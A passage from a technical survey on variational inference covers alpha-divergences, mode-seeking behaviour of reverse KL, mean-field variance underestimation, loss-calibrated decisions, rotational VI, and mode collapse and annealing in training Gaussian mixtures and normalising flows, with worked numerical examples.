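D_α(p||q) = ( 1 − Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) )

The formula gives zero divided by zero at α = 0 and α = 1, but its limits there are the reverse KL and the forward KL, respectively. Replacing α with 1 − α has the same effect as swapping p and q, so the divergence at α = 0.5 is symmetric in p and q. At that value, it is proportional to the squared Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between the square roots of the probabilities.

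The same argument as before gives the divergence when q leaves out modes. If q matches a separate component of weight w, the sum in the formula equals w^α, and the divergence is (1 − w^α)/(α(1 − α)). When q leaves out half the target, the divergence is 0.69 at α = 0, 1.17 at α = 0.5, 5.2 at α = 0.9 and infinite at α = 1.

The better fit changes from one mode to both somewhere between reverse and forward KL. For the target with components at −4 and 4, N(4, 1) has a divergence of 1.17 at α = 0.5, while the best Gaussian centred on 0 covers both modes and has a lower divergence of 0.94. Their divergences are equal at about α = 0.4. For Minka's mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian from the first section, the best single Gaussian changed most sharply around α = 0.5. For the pair of binary variables from the same section, the fit gives an outcome zero probability whenever α is 0.5 or less.

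The value of α at which the best fit switches from one mode to several depends on the target. According to Minka, divergences with α between 0 and 1 are not zero-forcing and tend to represent several modes, but they can still miss modes that are far from most of the probability. This happens because, in the formula, the penalty for omitting a mode is finite for every α below 1, while the penalty for stretching a Gaussian across a gap increases with the width of the gap.

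Values of α below 0 penalise false positives more heavily than reverse KL does, which can make the approximation extremely narrow. Minka's example is a row of 100 identical Gaussians that together form a plateau. He says the best single Gaussian is only as wide as one of them, which is correct in the limit of very negative α but not for reverse KL. If the components have variance 1, the divergence at α = −1 is infinite unless the variance of q is below 2, because q's tails are otherwise too heavy relative to p's. The upper limit on the variance is 1 − 1/α, which approaches 1 as α becomes more negative.

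A Gaussian fitted by minimising reverse KL can cover many components at once if they overlap, because there are no gaps between them to penalise. When the components are spaced one standard deviation apart, the best-fitting Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 17 and a reverse KL of 0.43, while a Gaussian only as wide as one component has a reverse KL of 3.19. The plateau formed by the components has a standard deviation of about 29, so reverse KL still understates the spread considerably.

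### What "mode-seeking" does and does not mean

Despite the label "mode-seeking", which suggests that reverse KL favours the target's highest point, the probability a peak contains matters much more than its height. Suppose a target has 30% of its probability in a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation 0.1 and 70% in a wide one of standard deviation 2, with the two far apart. The narrow peak is more than eight times as high, yet reverse KL favours the wide one, because matching it gives a divergence of only −log 0.7 = 0.36 nats, compared with −log 0.3 = 1.20 nats for the narrow one.

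The two terms of the ELBO show why this happens. We assume the target is normalised, so log Z = 0. The expected log density is −0.32 for the narrow fit and −2.47 for the wide one, which favours the tall peak. But the entropy, which can be negative for a continuous distribution, is −0.88 for the narrow fit and 2.11 for the wide one. The wide fit therefore has the higher ELBO, at −0.36 compared with −1.20. Minka finds the same preference for mass over height in his example with strongly negative α.

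Reverse KL does not always lose modes. If the family contains the target, both KLs have the same optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-peaked target. When they fit a single Gaussian, the reverse KL fit covers one peak and the forward KL fit spreads over both. When they fit a flexible distribution, with a separately adjustable probability for each of many values, both KLs give a close match with two peaks. The usual contrast between the KLs therefore describes how their fits differ when the family is too restricted to match the target, although training can still lose modes in a flexible family.

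Methods associated with forward KL can lose modes too. Expectation propagation splits the target into factors and approximates each one in turn, using forward KL as the local measure of fit. Textbooks commonly say that it averages over modes. Stephenson and Broderick (2016), in *Understanding Covariance Estimates in Expectation Propagation*, ran it on 100 data points from two clusters. The posterior for the two cluster centres had two modes, one for each way of labelling the clusters. The algorithm settled on one mode when the true centres were far apart, at 2 and 5, and placed its approximation between the modes when they were closer together.

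The shape of the approximation q may be part of the reason. Stephenson and Broderick prove a theorem about targets made of two symmetrically placed copies of the same distribution. If log q is concave, as it is for a Gaussian, the forward KL is at least as low with q midway between the copies as with q on top of one of them. If log q is convex on either side of its centre, the opposite holds.

A Student's t-distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and its log density is concave near the centre and convex further out. Suppose the target is two very narrow, equally weighted spikes 10 units apart, and q is a t-distribution with one degree of freedom and a scale of 1. If q is centred midway between the spikes, its log density at each spike is 3.26 below its peak. If q is centred on one spike, its log density is at its peak there and 4.62 below the peak at the other spike, an average drop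 of 2.31. The forward KL is therefore lower with q on one spike. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the average drop is 12.5 midway and 25 on one spike, so the forward KL is lower with q midway.

In the clustering experiment, the approximate distribution of the centres was a t-distribution, which fits this explanation. But Stephenson and Broderick acknowledge that the explanation is only partial, because expectation propagation minimises forward KL one factor at a time and does not necessarily minimise it for the whole target.

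### Acting on an approximation that omits a mode

People often use a posterior to choose between actions, and a small omission can then do a great deal of harm. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.1 and, if it is true, failing to take a precaution leads to a loss of 100. Taking the precaution leads to a loss of 1. Under the true posterior, the expected loss without the precaution is 10, so it is worth taking. Under an approximation that leaves out the hypothesis, that expected loss is zero, so doing nothing looks better. The reverse KL of that approximation can be as low as 0.11 nats, and it would be the same if the potential loss were a million, because the objective does not include the losses.

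The omission makes no difference if the potential loss is below 10, because the precaution is then not worth taking anyway. Whether a given value of the reverse KL is acceptable therefore depends on the decision.

*Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) uses the example of a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. The operator can shut the plant down at a moderate cost or keep it running and risk a meltdown. The posterior has a large mode at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical temperature. A Gaussian fitted by reverse KL ignores the small mode. A Gaussian fitted by forward KL is wider, but both give overheating a probability so low that the operator would wrongly keep the plant running.

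An invented example shows how both can fail. The temperature, on an arbitrary scale, follows N(0, 1) with probability 0.9 and N(6, 1) with probability 0.1, and the critical temperature is 5. A shutdown has a loss of 1 and a meltdown has a loss of 50.

| Distribution | Probability of exceeding 5 | Expected cost of running | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 8.4% | 4.2 | Shut down |
| N(0, 1), close to the reverse-KL fit | 0.00003% | 0.00001 | Keep running |
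| N(0.6, 4.24), the forward-KL fit | 1.6% | 0.8 | Keep running |

The forward-KL fit has the correct mean and variance, but the decision depends on the probability above 5, which is off by a factor of five because the fit is a single Gaussian. Covering more of the target therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision. In this example, the forward-KL fit would lead to a good decision if the potential loss were 100, because the expected cost of running under the fit would then be 1.6.

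Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose judging an approximation by the extra loss from acting on it. In the table, both fits lead to an expected loss of 4.2 where 1 was possible, so both have an excess of 3.2. Computing this excess requires the true posterior, so their practical algorithm alternates between choosing an action and refitting q to account for the losses. In tests on a classification problem, it did better than a standard method that ignored the losses, especially when some mistakes led to much larger losses than others. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) develops the same approach for decisions with a continuous range of outcomes, again because standard approximations are not guaranteed to be accurate in the regions that matter most for the decision.

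This approach requires knowing the losses before fitting the approximation. With only two possible actions, infinitely many approximations lead to the right action, and some of them describe the rest of the posterior badly. An approximation tuned to the shutdown decision might be of little use to an engineer who later wants to know how hot the plant is likely to be.

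## Approximations that treat variables as independent

Mean-field approximations treat the variables as independent. Fitting one by minimising reverse KL usually gives variances that are too small when the target has a single mode, and the approximation may keep only one mode when the target has several.

### Two correlated variables

Suppose the target is a Gaussian over x and y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Its contours are narrow ellipses along the diagonal. Without the normalising constant,

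log p̃(x, y) = −( x² − 1.8xy + y² ) / 0.38

where 0.38 is twice 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The coordinate update sets the log of each factor to the average of this expression over the other factor, plus a constant. If the factor for y has mean m_y, then

log q₁(x) = −( x² − 1.8 m_y x ) / 0.38 + constant

This is the log density of a Gaussian with mean 0.9 m_y and variance 0.19. Similarly, the factor for y has mean 0.9 m_x and variance 0.19. Each variance reaches its final value after one update, while every full cycle multiplies the means by 0.81, so they shrink towards 0. The optimum has the correct means, but its variances are 0.19 instead of 1.

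Minimising forward KL instead makes both variances 1. Apart from a constant, forward KL equals −E_p[log q₁(x)] − E_p[log q₂(y)]. Each term is smallest when its factor equals the target's marginal distribution, which is the distribution of that variable on its own.

The figure of 0.19 is the variance of x when we know y, in which case the mean of x is 0.9y. If we don't know y, we have to add the variance of 0.9y, which is 0.81, and the total is 1. The mean-field fit includes only the 0.19 because its distribution for x cannot shift when y changes.

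Widening the approximation would put probability where the target has almost none. At the point (1, −1), the target's density is e⁻¹⁰ times its peak, or about 0.00005, while an independent approximation with variances of 1 still has 0.37 times its peak density. The reverse KL of that approximation is 3.43 nats, compared with 0.83 for the one with variances of 0.19. Under forward KL, the two values are swapped.

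### What each divergence gets right

Whether the fit understates uncertainty depends partly on which measure we use. The marginal variance of a variable is its variance when we know nothing about the others. For a Gaussian, the marginal precision is 1 divided by the variance that remains when we know all the others, so in the example it is 1/0.19 = 5.26. The generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is 0.19 here, and for a Gaussian it determines the entropy.

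*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that no factorised approximation can match more than one of these measures if the target's variables are correlated. This holds for every divergence and does not require Gaussian distributions. In the example, the target's determinant is 0.19. Variances of 1 give a determinant of 1, and variances of 0.19 give 0.036. Matching the target's determinant requires variances of 0.44.

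The table shows the fit that minimises each divergence in the example. The two score-based divergences compare the slopes of the log densities instead of the densities.

| Divergence minimised | Variance of each variable | Error in entropy, in nats | Correct measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based, averaged over q | 0.10 | −1.42 | None |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | −0.83 | Precision |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 | Entropy |
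| Forward KL | 1 | +0.83 | Variance |
| Score-based, averaged over p | 1.81 | +1.42 | None |

Margossian and colleagues prove that the variances follow this order for every correlated Gaussian target and increase as α goes from 0 to 1. With three or more variables, the score-based divergences can give a variance of zero or infinity. Exactly one value of α between 0 and 1 gives the correct entropy, but it depends on the number of variables and their correlations, so an analyst cannot choose it in advance.

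The ordering is less reliable for non-Gaussian targets. In tests on one Gaussian and five non-Gaussian targets, the variances followed the predicted order for the Gaussian and two of the others, but not for two hierarchical models and a model of financial volatility. The entropies of the fits followed the order in all six cases, but there were no reliable values for the true entropies, so the tests could not show which fit came closest.

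Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, attribute the entropy error to two opposing effects. In the example, ignoring the correlation while keeping the variances at 1 raises the entropy by 0.83 nats. Shrinking the variances to 0.19 then lowers it by 1.66 nats, leaving it 0.83 too low. In large systems the two effects can almost cancel. With 1,000 variables and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, each mean-field variance is about a tenth of the true one, but the entropy is only about 4 nats below the true value of 272.

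### When understated variance is harmless

If an analyst needs only the means, variances that are too small may do no harm. For example, an investor who wants the highest expected return needs only the expected return of each option. For a Gaussian target, the mean-field means are exact. Margossian and Saul also used a Gaussian with independent variables to recover the exact mean of a symmetric, heavy-tailed distribution with a correlation of 0.9.

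Asymmetry in the target is more likely than correlation to cause errors in the estimated means. The "eight schools" model, a standard test case, estimates the effect of coaching on exam results in eight schools. When Margossian and Saul fitted Gaussians that allowed for correlations, the average scaled error in the means was 0.68. After a change of variables that made the posterior much more symmetric, the error was 0.004. Some asymmetry is tolerable. *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (Margossian, Rankin and Saul, 2025) studies a funnel-shaped target in which one variable sets the scale of all the others. The target is asymmetric in the scale variable, but a Gaussian fit still gives the correct means for the others.

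Reverse KL may even be the better choice for some purposes. Some MCMC methods run faster when each variable is rescaled, and there is recent evidence that precisions are a better guide to the rescaling than variances. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul suggest estimating the precisions with a reverse-KL mean-field fit, but have not tested the idea.

The variances do matter for intervals and for averages of nonlinear functions. In the correlated example, the fit's 95% interval for x is −0.85 to 0.85, but under the target x falls in that range only 61% of the time. If x is the logarithm of a price, the average price is e^0.5 = 1.65 under the target and e^0.095 = 1.10 under the fit.

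An approximation's variance can be further off for a combination of variables than for each variable alone. The variance of x + y is 3.8 under the target and 0.38 under the reverse-KL fit, so someone adding up two correlated losses would underestimate the variance of the total tenfold. The variance of x − y is 0.2 under the target and 0.38 under the fit, so the fit overstates it. *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (2023) compares an approximation's variance with the target's for every weighted sum of the variables and uses the lowest ratio as its measure of accuracy. In the example this ratio is 0.1. For the forward-KL fit it is 0.53, but that fit overstates the variance of x − y tenfold.

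### Two variables that must be equal

When the target has several modes, assuming independence can change the means as well. In Minka's example from the first section, two binary variables are both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4, and the reverse-KL fit puts all its probability on (1, 1). The second variable is a copy of the first, so it adds no information, but without it the fit would give 0 its correct probability of 1/4.

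The fit also loses (0, 0) for every other α up to 0.5, and a short calculation shows why. Let r be the probability that the approximation gives to 0, which at the optimum is the same for both variables. The approximation then gives (0, 0) a probability of r² and (1, 1) a probability of (1 − r)². For α between 0 and 1, minimising the divergence means maximising

(1/4)^α r^(2(1−α)) + (3/4)^α (1 − r)^(2(1−α))

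If α is below 0.5, the exponent 2(1 − α) is greater than 1. Both terms then curve upwards as functions of r, so their sum is largest at one end of the range. That end is r = 0, because 1 is the likelier value. At α = 0.5 the sum is a straight line, and r = 0 is still the best choice. Above 0.5 both terms curve downwards and the maximum lies in between, at

r / (1 − r) = (1/3)^(α/(2α−1))

This gives r = 0.04 at α = 0.6 and r = 0.16 at α = 0.75. At α = 1, which is forward KL, r has the correct value of 0.25.

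The forward-KL fit matches the distribution of each variable but not their joint distribution. It gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 3/16 each, so it puts 3/8 of its probability on impossible outcomes. It also makes (1, 1) nine times as probable as (0, 0), when the true ratio is three. Minka concludes that neither fit is inherently better, since reverse KL gives zero probability to outcomes that are impossible under the target, and forward KL preserves the marginal distributions.

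The threshold would still be 0.5 if the two values had probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, but it rises with the number of variables. If n variables must all be equal, the exponent becomes n(1 − α), and the approximation puts all its probability on the more likely value for every α up to 1 − 1/n. With ten variables the threshold is 0.9, so even a divergence close to forward KL would lose a mode.

### Modes placed diagonally

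Sheng and colleagues extend this kind of result to continuous targets. Their main case is a mixture of two components, P₀ with weight w and P₁ with weight 1 − w. The components are ε-separated if there are two different coordinates, j and k, and two thresholds, b_j and b_k, such that

P₀( x_j < b_j and x_k < b_k ) ≥ 1 − ε

P₁( x_j > b_j and x_k > b_k ) ≥ 1 − ε

In a plot of the two coordinates, P₀ is almost entirely in the lower left quadrant and P₁ is almost entirely in the upper right. The definition allows us to flip either axis, so components in the upper left and lower right also satisfy it.

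The components have to differ in two coordinates because a mean-field approximation can fit components that differ in only one. Sheng and colleagues test a target with two round clusters, centred at (−2.5, 0) and (2.5, 0). The mean-field fit recovers both because its factors need not be Gaussian, so the factor for the first coordinate can have two peaks.

When ε = 0, mean-field approximations leave out a component for the same reason as in the binary example. A product distribution that gives some probability to both the lower left and the upper right quadrants also gives some to the lower right, where the target has none. Any product distribution with a finite reverse KL must therefore put all its probability in the region of one component.

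Real components usually overlap slightly, so ε is small but positive. If the approximation puts at least c in each of the two diagonal quadrants, independence forces at least 2√c(1 − √c) into the other two. Even c = 0.04 means that 32% of the probability is in the wrong place. The target has at most ε there, so the reverse KL is at least the misplaced probability times log(1/ε), minus log 2. The optimum cannot have a higher reverse KL than other product distributions, which limits how much probability it can misplace. Let b be log 2 plus the lowest reverse KL that any product distribution achieves, and let t = b / log(1/ε). If ε is at most e^(−2b), then for every optimal approximation

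smaller of the two quadrant probabilities ≤ ( (1 − √(1 − 2t)) / 2 )²

The bound approaches zero as ε does, provided that b stays bounded.

One example is an equal mixture of two round Gaussians of variance 1, centred on (−m, −m) and (m, m). The Gaussian that matches one component has a reverse KL of at most log 2, so b is at most log 4. The condition on ε fails at m = 1. The bound is 11% at m = 2, 1.8% at m = 3 and 0.3% at m = 5. It is very loose, since at m = 3 a Gaussian that matches one component puts only about two millionths of its probability in the other component's quadrant. The theorem applies to the exact optimum, so a better optimiser would not recover the missing component.

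In their revised paper, Sheng and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of components, as long as every pair is ε-separated. The optimal approximation again puts nearly all its probability in one component's region, but the condition on ε is much stricter. For ten equally weighted components that are themselves product distributions, ε must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

### Switching between components

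When ε = 0, the optimum is the best fit to P₀ or the best fit to P₁. Let a₀ and a₁ be the lowest reverse KLs that product distributions can achieve for the two components separately. By the formula for the price of omission, keeping P₀ gives a total of a₀ − log w and keeping P₁ gives a₁ − log(1 − w). The totals are equal at the critical weight

w* = 1 / ( 1 + exp(a₁ − a₀) )

If w is above w*, the approximation keeps P₀, and if it is below, the approximation keeps P₁.

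If both components are themselves product distributions, a₀ and a₁ are zero and the critical weight is 0.5, so the approximation fits the heavier component. If P₀ is instead the Gaussian with correlation 0.9 and P₁ is a round Gaussian far away from it, then a₀ = 0.83, a₁ = 0, and the critical weight is about 0.70. At w = 0.69, the approximation leaves out P₀, which has 69% of the probability, because P₁ is easier to fit. At w = 0.70, it leaves out P₁ instead. A few extra data points could therefore shift the weight enough to move all the estimates from one component to the other.

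### Rotating the coordinates

The theorem depends on the choice of coordinates, and this suggests a remedy. For the two round Gaussians at (−m, −m) and (m, m), define

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2

These are the original axes turned by 45 degrees. The target has two equal peaks along u, at −√2m and √2m, and is a standard Gaussian along v. Since u and v are independent, a mean-field approximation in these coordinates can match the target exactly. The same rotation also turns the two variables with correlation 0.9 into independent variables with variances of 1.9 and 0.1.

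Sheng and colleagues propose rotational variational inference, which searches for the best rotation and the best product distribution together by alternating gradient steps on the factors and the rotation. Because the search includes the unrotated axes, its optimum is never worse than the ordinary mean-field one. The search may still stop at a poor local optimum, so they recommend running it from several random starts and keeping the fit with the highest ELBO.

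They prove that for a mixture of two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix, the method can represent the target exactly if the line between the two centres runs along a principal axis of the covariance. Otherwise it can still lose a mode. Suppose two equally weighted components are far apart along the x-axis, and x and y have a correlation of 0.9 within each. A product distribution can cover both components only if it keeps the original axes, and the reverse KL is then at least 0.83. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, it can match one component exactly and leave out the other, which gives a reverse KL of log 2 ≈ 0.69. This is lower, so the optimum omits half of the target even though the method can rotate the axes.

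In experiments on six two-dimensional targets, rotation recovered both modes in several cases where the mean-field fit collapsed, including one with round clusters at (−8, −8) and (8, 8). Rotation failed when the clusters were far apart and had different shapes. Langevin Monte Carlo, an MCMC method, also missed a mode in that case.

Sheng and colleagues also fitted two posteriors for clustering models, one based on 1,000 simulated observations and the other on the durations of 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. Both posteriors have two equally probable modes, which differ only in the names of the clusters. In all five runs on each posterior, the mean-field fit gave one mode a probability of zero. With rotation, the mode given less probability received an average of 0.27 for the simulated data and 0.30 for the geyser data. The correct value is 0.5. The starting points included approximations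 that already covered both modes, with an axis running from one mode to the other. The results therefore show that rotation can keep modes that an analyst already knows about, but are weaker evidence that it can find unknown ones.

The paper leaves a remedy for more than two components to future work. A single rotation is unlikely to be enough, because the peaks of a product distribution form a rectangular grid, and three clusters at the corners of a triangle do not fit on such a grid without an unwanted fourth peak. *Rotated Mean-Field Variational Inference and Iterative Gaussianization* (2025) also describes a single rotation as limited, and repeats the procedure instead. Each round rotates the target, fits a product distribution, and uses that fit to transform the target into something closer to a standard Gaussian, which becomes the next target. The combined transformation can represent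 dependence that no single rotation would remove.

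## Losing modes during training when the family could represent them all

The mean-field theorem of Sheng and colleagues concerns the exact optimum within a family that cannot represent the target. Even when the family contains the target, training often stops at an approximation that covers only some of the modes.

### Convex in the distribution but not in the parameters

Reverse KL is a convex function of q. If we mix two approximations by drawing from each with equal probability, the reverse KL of the mixture is at most the average of their reverse KLs. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an optimiser that could change q in any direction would always reach the target.

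Training instead changes the parameters of q, and reverse KL is usually not convex in those parameters. Suppose the target is again the equal mixture of N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1). Using either component alone as q gives a reverse KL of 0.69. Mixing the two components equally gives the target, with a reverse KL of 0, but averaging their means gives N(0, 1), with a reverse KL of 5.4.

Suppose now that q has two equally weighted Gaussians, both centred at 4. Moving even 1% of the probability directly to the other mode would lower the reverse KL from 0.69 to 0.64. But gradient descent on the means has to slide one of the Gaussians across the gap, and the reverse KL is about 2.4 when that Gaussian is halfway across.

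The gradient is also an average over samples from q, which rarely include the missing mode. If q is N(4, 1), about one sample in a billion lands within two standard deviations of −4. With 128 samples per training step, this happens in about one step in eight million. Larger batches hardly help, because even the exact average weights the missing region by its tiny probability under q. A language model that learns from its own answers has a similar problem.

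### Two Gaussians fitted to two Gaussians

Soletskyi and colleagues analyse nearly the simplest case in which this can happen. The target in d dimensions is a mixture of N(μ, I) with weight w and N(−μ, I) with weight 1 − w, where I denotes a variance of 1 in every direction. μ has length R, so the modes are 2R apart. The approximation is a mixture of N(μ₁, I) and N(μ₂, I) with weights w₁ and w₂. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so neither sampling noise nor a poor step size can explain a failure.

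They first fix the weights at their correct values and keep both means at length R. Three correlations then describe the whole of training, however many dimensions there are:

m₁ = μ₁·μ / R²,  m₂ = μ₂·μ / R²,  s = μ₁·μ₂ / R²

Each is the cosine of an angle. If m₁ = 1, the first mean is at μ, and if m₁ = −1, it is at −μ. If s = 1, the two means coincide. The correct solution is m₁ = 1, m₂ = −1 and s = −1. The first correlation changes at the rate

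dm₁/dt = −(m₂ − m₁s) f(s) − w₁(1 − m₁²) g(m₁)

and there are similar equations for m₂ and s. The function f comes from the entropy of q and is always positive. It pushes the two means apart. The function g comes from log p and pulls each mean towards one of the target's modes.

The push is weak when R is large, because two Gaussians that hardly overlap gain almost no entropy by moving further apart. With R = 3, equal weights and the means at right angles, f is about 0.013, while g has a magnitude close to 1 near a mode. Each mean therefore moves almost independently of the other, and both can end up at the same mode.

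Soletskyi and colleagues find that training can stop at the correct solution or at a flipped solution, which covers both modes but swaps their weights. It can also stop where the two means coincide, but these points are unstable, so a small disturbance moves training away from them. In numerical experiments, they find another kind of stopping point, where both means are close to the same mode without quite coinciding. This kind is stable and exists only when R is above a critical value. If the target's weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the reverse KL is about 0.41 when both means are at the heavier mode, compared with 0.23 for the flipped solution and 0 for the correct one.

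### Where the means start

Above the critical distance, the result depends on the starting point. An analyst who doesn't know where the modes are might start the means in random directions. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so m₁ and m₂ start close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d.

The pull g changes direction at m = −log( w/(1 − w) ) / (2R²). For R = 3 and w = 0.8 this is −0.077, slightly on the lighter mode's side of the midpoint. If we ignore the weak push between the means, each mean moves to the heavier mode if it starts above −0.077 and to the lighter mode if it starts below, so training finds both modes only if the means start on different sides of that boundary.

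| Dimensions | Standard deviation of m₁ at the start | Chance of starting on different sides |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 47% |
| 81 | 0.11 | 37% |
| 512 | 0.044 | 8% |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.05% |

Soletskyi and colleagues estimate that random starts have a reasonable chance of success while d is no larger than about R⁴, which is 81 here. In that range, they recommend restarting with another random seed. By the figures in the table, a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 28 runs in 512 dimensions and about 4,700 in 2,048. Even these counts are optimistic, because the means start at the correct distance from the origin, which an analyst would not usually know.

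### When a component loses its weight

If training adjusts the weights as well as the means, q can also collapse because one component loses nearly all its weight. For components that do not overlap, the best weight for each is proportional to exp(−D), where D is the reverse KL of that component on its own. Suppose the first mean has reached a mode and the second is still at right angles to it, equally far from both modes. Then D is roughly R² for the second component, so its best weight is about exp(−R²), or 0.002 when R = 2.5. The gradient for a mean is proportional to its component's weight, so the second mean almost stops moving.

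In simulations with ten dimensions, the second component recovered quickly at R = 1. At R = 1.9, its weight stayed near zero for a long time before recovering, which Soletskyi and colleagues call quasi-mode collapse. At R = 2.5, it did not recover. They estimate that the delay grows like exp(R²), which would make it about 220 times as long at R = 3 as at R = 1.9. Delays this long make it hard to tell a temporary collapse from a permanent one.

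Collapse also depends on how the algorithm keeps the weights summing to 1. One way is to write them as v₁/(v₁ + v₂) and v₂/(v₁ + v₂) and train v₁ and v₂. Another is to take an ordinary gradient step on the weights and then rescale them, which causes more collapse. When R is close to zero, rescaling drives one weight to 0 from almost any starting point, even though the objective favours neither component.

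### Normalising flows

A normalising flow transforms samples from a base distribution, usually a Gaussian, with an invertible function that has trainable parameters. Because the function is invertible, we can compute the density of q exactly, as the base density divided by the factor by which the function stretches space at that point. For example, if z comes from N(0, 1) and x = 3 + 2z, the function stretches distances by 2, the density halves, and x follows N(3, 4).

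The flows in these experiments are RealNVPs, which stack simple steps called coupling layers. Each layer splits the coordinates into two groups, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b·exp(u(a)) + v(a), where u and v are neural networks. To invert the layer, we subtract v(a) and multiply by exp(−u(a)), so we never have to invert the networks. A flow is continuous, so it cannot split one cloud completely in two, but it can make the bridge between two clouds negligibly thin.

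In the failed flow run from the first section, R was 3.1, so the modes were 6.2 apart. Two clouds began to form but only one remained, much as when a component loses its weight.

Soletskyi and colleagues then searched for the critical distance R in up to 128 dimensions, with ten random seeds for each setting. Flows also have a critical distance, and it falls as the number of dimensions rises. Moving the base Gaussian away from the origin made little difference. Using a base with two randomly placed peaks helped, and some seeds then avoided collapse at every distance tried. The mixture of two Gaussians had a slightly higher critical distance than the flows with a single-peaked base, so the extra flexibility of a neural network did not help prevent collapse.

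### Annealing

A common remedy is annealing, which starts with an easier target and gradually changes it into the real one. The easier target is proportional to p(x)^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Physicists call 1/λ the temperature. For R = 3 and w = 0.8, the density midway between the modes is only 1.4% of the density at the heavier peak. With λ = 1/90 it is 95%, so the two modes are almost joined. Up to a constant, the reverse KL to the tempered target, divided by λ, is

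−E_q[ log p(x) ] − H(q)/λ

At λ = 1 this is the negative ELBO. A smaller λ gives the entropy more weight, which strengthens the push between the means.

Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, extend the two-Gaussian analysis to this case. They let the variances of q change during training and fix its weights at 0.5. The schedule is

λ(t) = λ₀^(1 − t/t₀) until time t₀, and λ(t) = 1 afterwards

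Three strategies were compared on a target with d = 512, R = 3 and w = 0.8. Without annealing, when q starts with variances of 1, both means go to the same mode. When q starts wide enough to cover both modes, the variances shrink rapidly to 1 and the means still go to the same mode. With annealing from λ₀ = 1/90 over time t₀ = 25, q finds both modes.

The wide start fails because the modes differ along only one of the 512 dimensions. In the other 511, the target is a Gaussian with variance 1, and because there are so many of these dimensions, they almost entirely determine the variance of q. Without annealing, the amount by which q's variance exceeds 1 shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time, so a starting variance of 90 falls below 2 in about 4.5 units, before the means have separated.

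Holding the variances at a high value does not help either. In the equations for the means, the push is divided by λσ², where σ² is the variance of q, so at σ² = 90 the push is 90 times weaker with λ = 1 than with λ = 1/90. Annealing keeps λσ² close to 1, so q stays wide and the push stays strong.

At high temperature, the push first drives the two means to opposite sides of the origin. A slower instability then moves one mean towards each mode, at a rate proportional to R√λ. The means must be on different sides of the boundary between the modes by the time λ reaches roughly 1/R², because after that each mean goes to whichever mode attracts it.

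This creates a trade-off. If the starting temperature is too low, the means have too little time to separate. If it is too high, √λ is tiny at first and training spends much of its time making little progress. Fogliani and colleagues derive a formula for the probability of collapse, with one constant that they fit to their simulations. For the target above, it gives these values:

| Starting temperature, 1/λ₀ | t₀ = 15 | t₀ = 25 | t₀ = 50 |
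|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 73% | 46% | 11% |
| 90 | 48% | 17% | 1% |
| 9,000 | 76% | 40% | 6% |

The formula closely matches simulations from 100 random starts when the starting temperature is high, but matches them less well when the temperature starts near R² = 9, so the top row is the least certain. At very high starting temperatures, the probability depends almost entirely on the annealing rate, log(1/λ₀)/t₀. An analyst who does not know how far apart the modes are should therefore raise the starting temperature and the annealing time together, so that the rate does not increase.

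RealNVP flows in 128 dimensions showed the same trade-off on both a two-mode and a five-mode target. When Fogliani and colleagues let the Gaussian mixture's weights change, annealing too fast from a high temperature often made one weight vanish.

All of these targets have modes of equal width, which makes annealing easier. Raising p to the power λ shifts probability towards wider modes. In d dimensions, if two separate Gaussian modes have equal probability and one is twice as wide as the other, the wide mode gets 2^(d(1 − λ)) times as much probability under the tempered target. With ten dimensions and λ = 0.5, the factor is 32. A narrow mode can therefore have very little probability early in annealing, when q is supposed to cover it.

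### Collapse in benchmarks, physics and chemistry

*Beyond ELBOs* tests many methods on mixtures of 40 Gaussians and of 15 heavier-tailed distributions. In 2 dimensions, every method except the mean-field one finds all the modes. In 50 and 200 dimensions, only methods based on diffusion, which turn noise into samples through many small random steps, avoid collapse, but their ELBOs are often poor. In the same benchmark, for methods that transform a starting distribution in stages, a wide start protects against collapse but gives a looser ELBO than a narrow start, which may reach only a few modes. This is consistent with the failure of the wide start above, since these methods also use intermediate targets.

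Physicists ran into this problem in lattice field theory, which computes the properties of a quantum field by sampling its values on a grid of points. In a standard test case, the distribution has two mirror-image modes, one with mostly positive values and one with mostly negative. MCMC can stay in one mode for a very long time because it moves in small steps. Flows produce independent samples, so physicists hoped they would avoid this. But in *Flow-based sampling for multimodal distributions in lattice field theory*, Hackett, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) found that training a flow by reverse KL with default settings often produced a model that covered only one mode.

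Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023) write in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* that the difficulty has moved from sampling to training. On a 16 × 8 grid, their ordinary reverse-KL flow dropped one of the two modes, which biased its estimate of the free energy, −T log Z at temperature T. Samples from only one of two equal modes give an estimate of Z that is half the true value, so the free energy estimate is too high by T log 2.

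Nicoli and colleagues also built the mirror symmetry into a flow, which forced it to give both modes equal probability. This worked on the small grid, but on a 64 × 8 grid the flow fitted the target badly. A flow trained by forward KL on 50 million MCMC samples matched the target on both grids. Most quantities can be computed directly from those samples, without the flow. The free energy is an exception, because computing it by MCMC alone takes a series of simulations at different settings, while the flow needs samples from only one.

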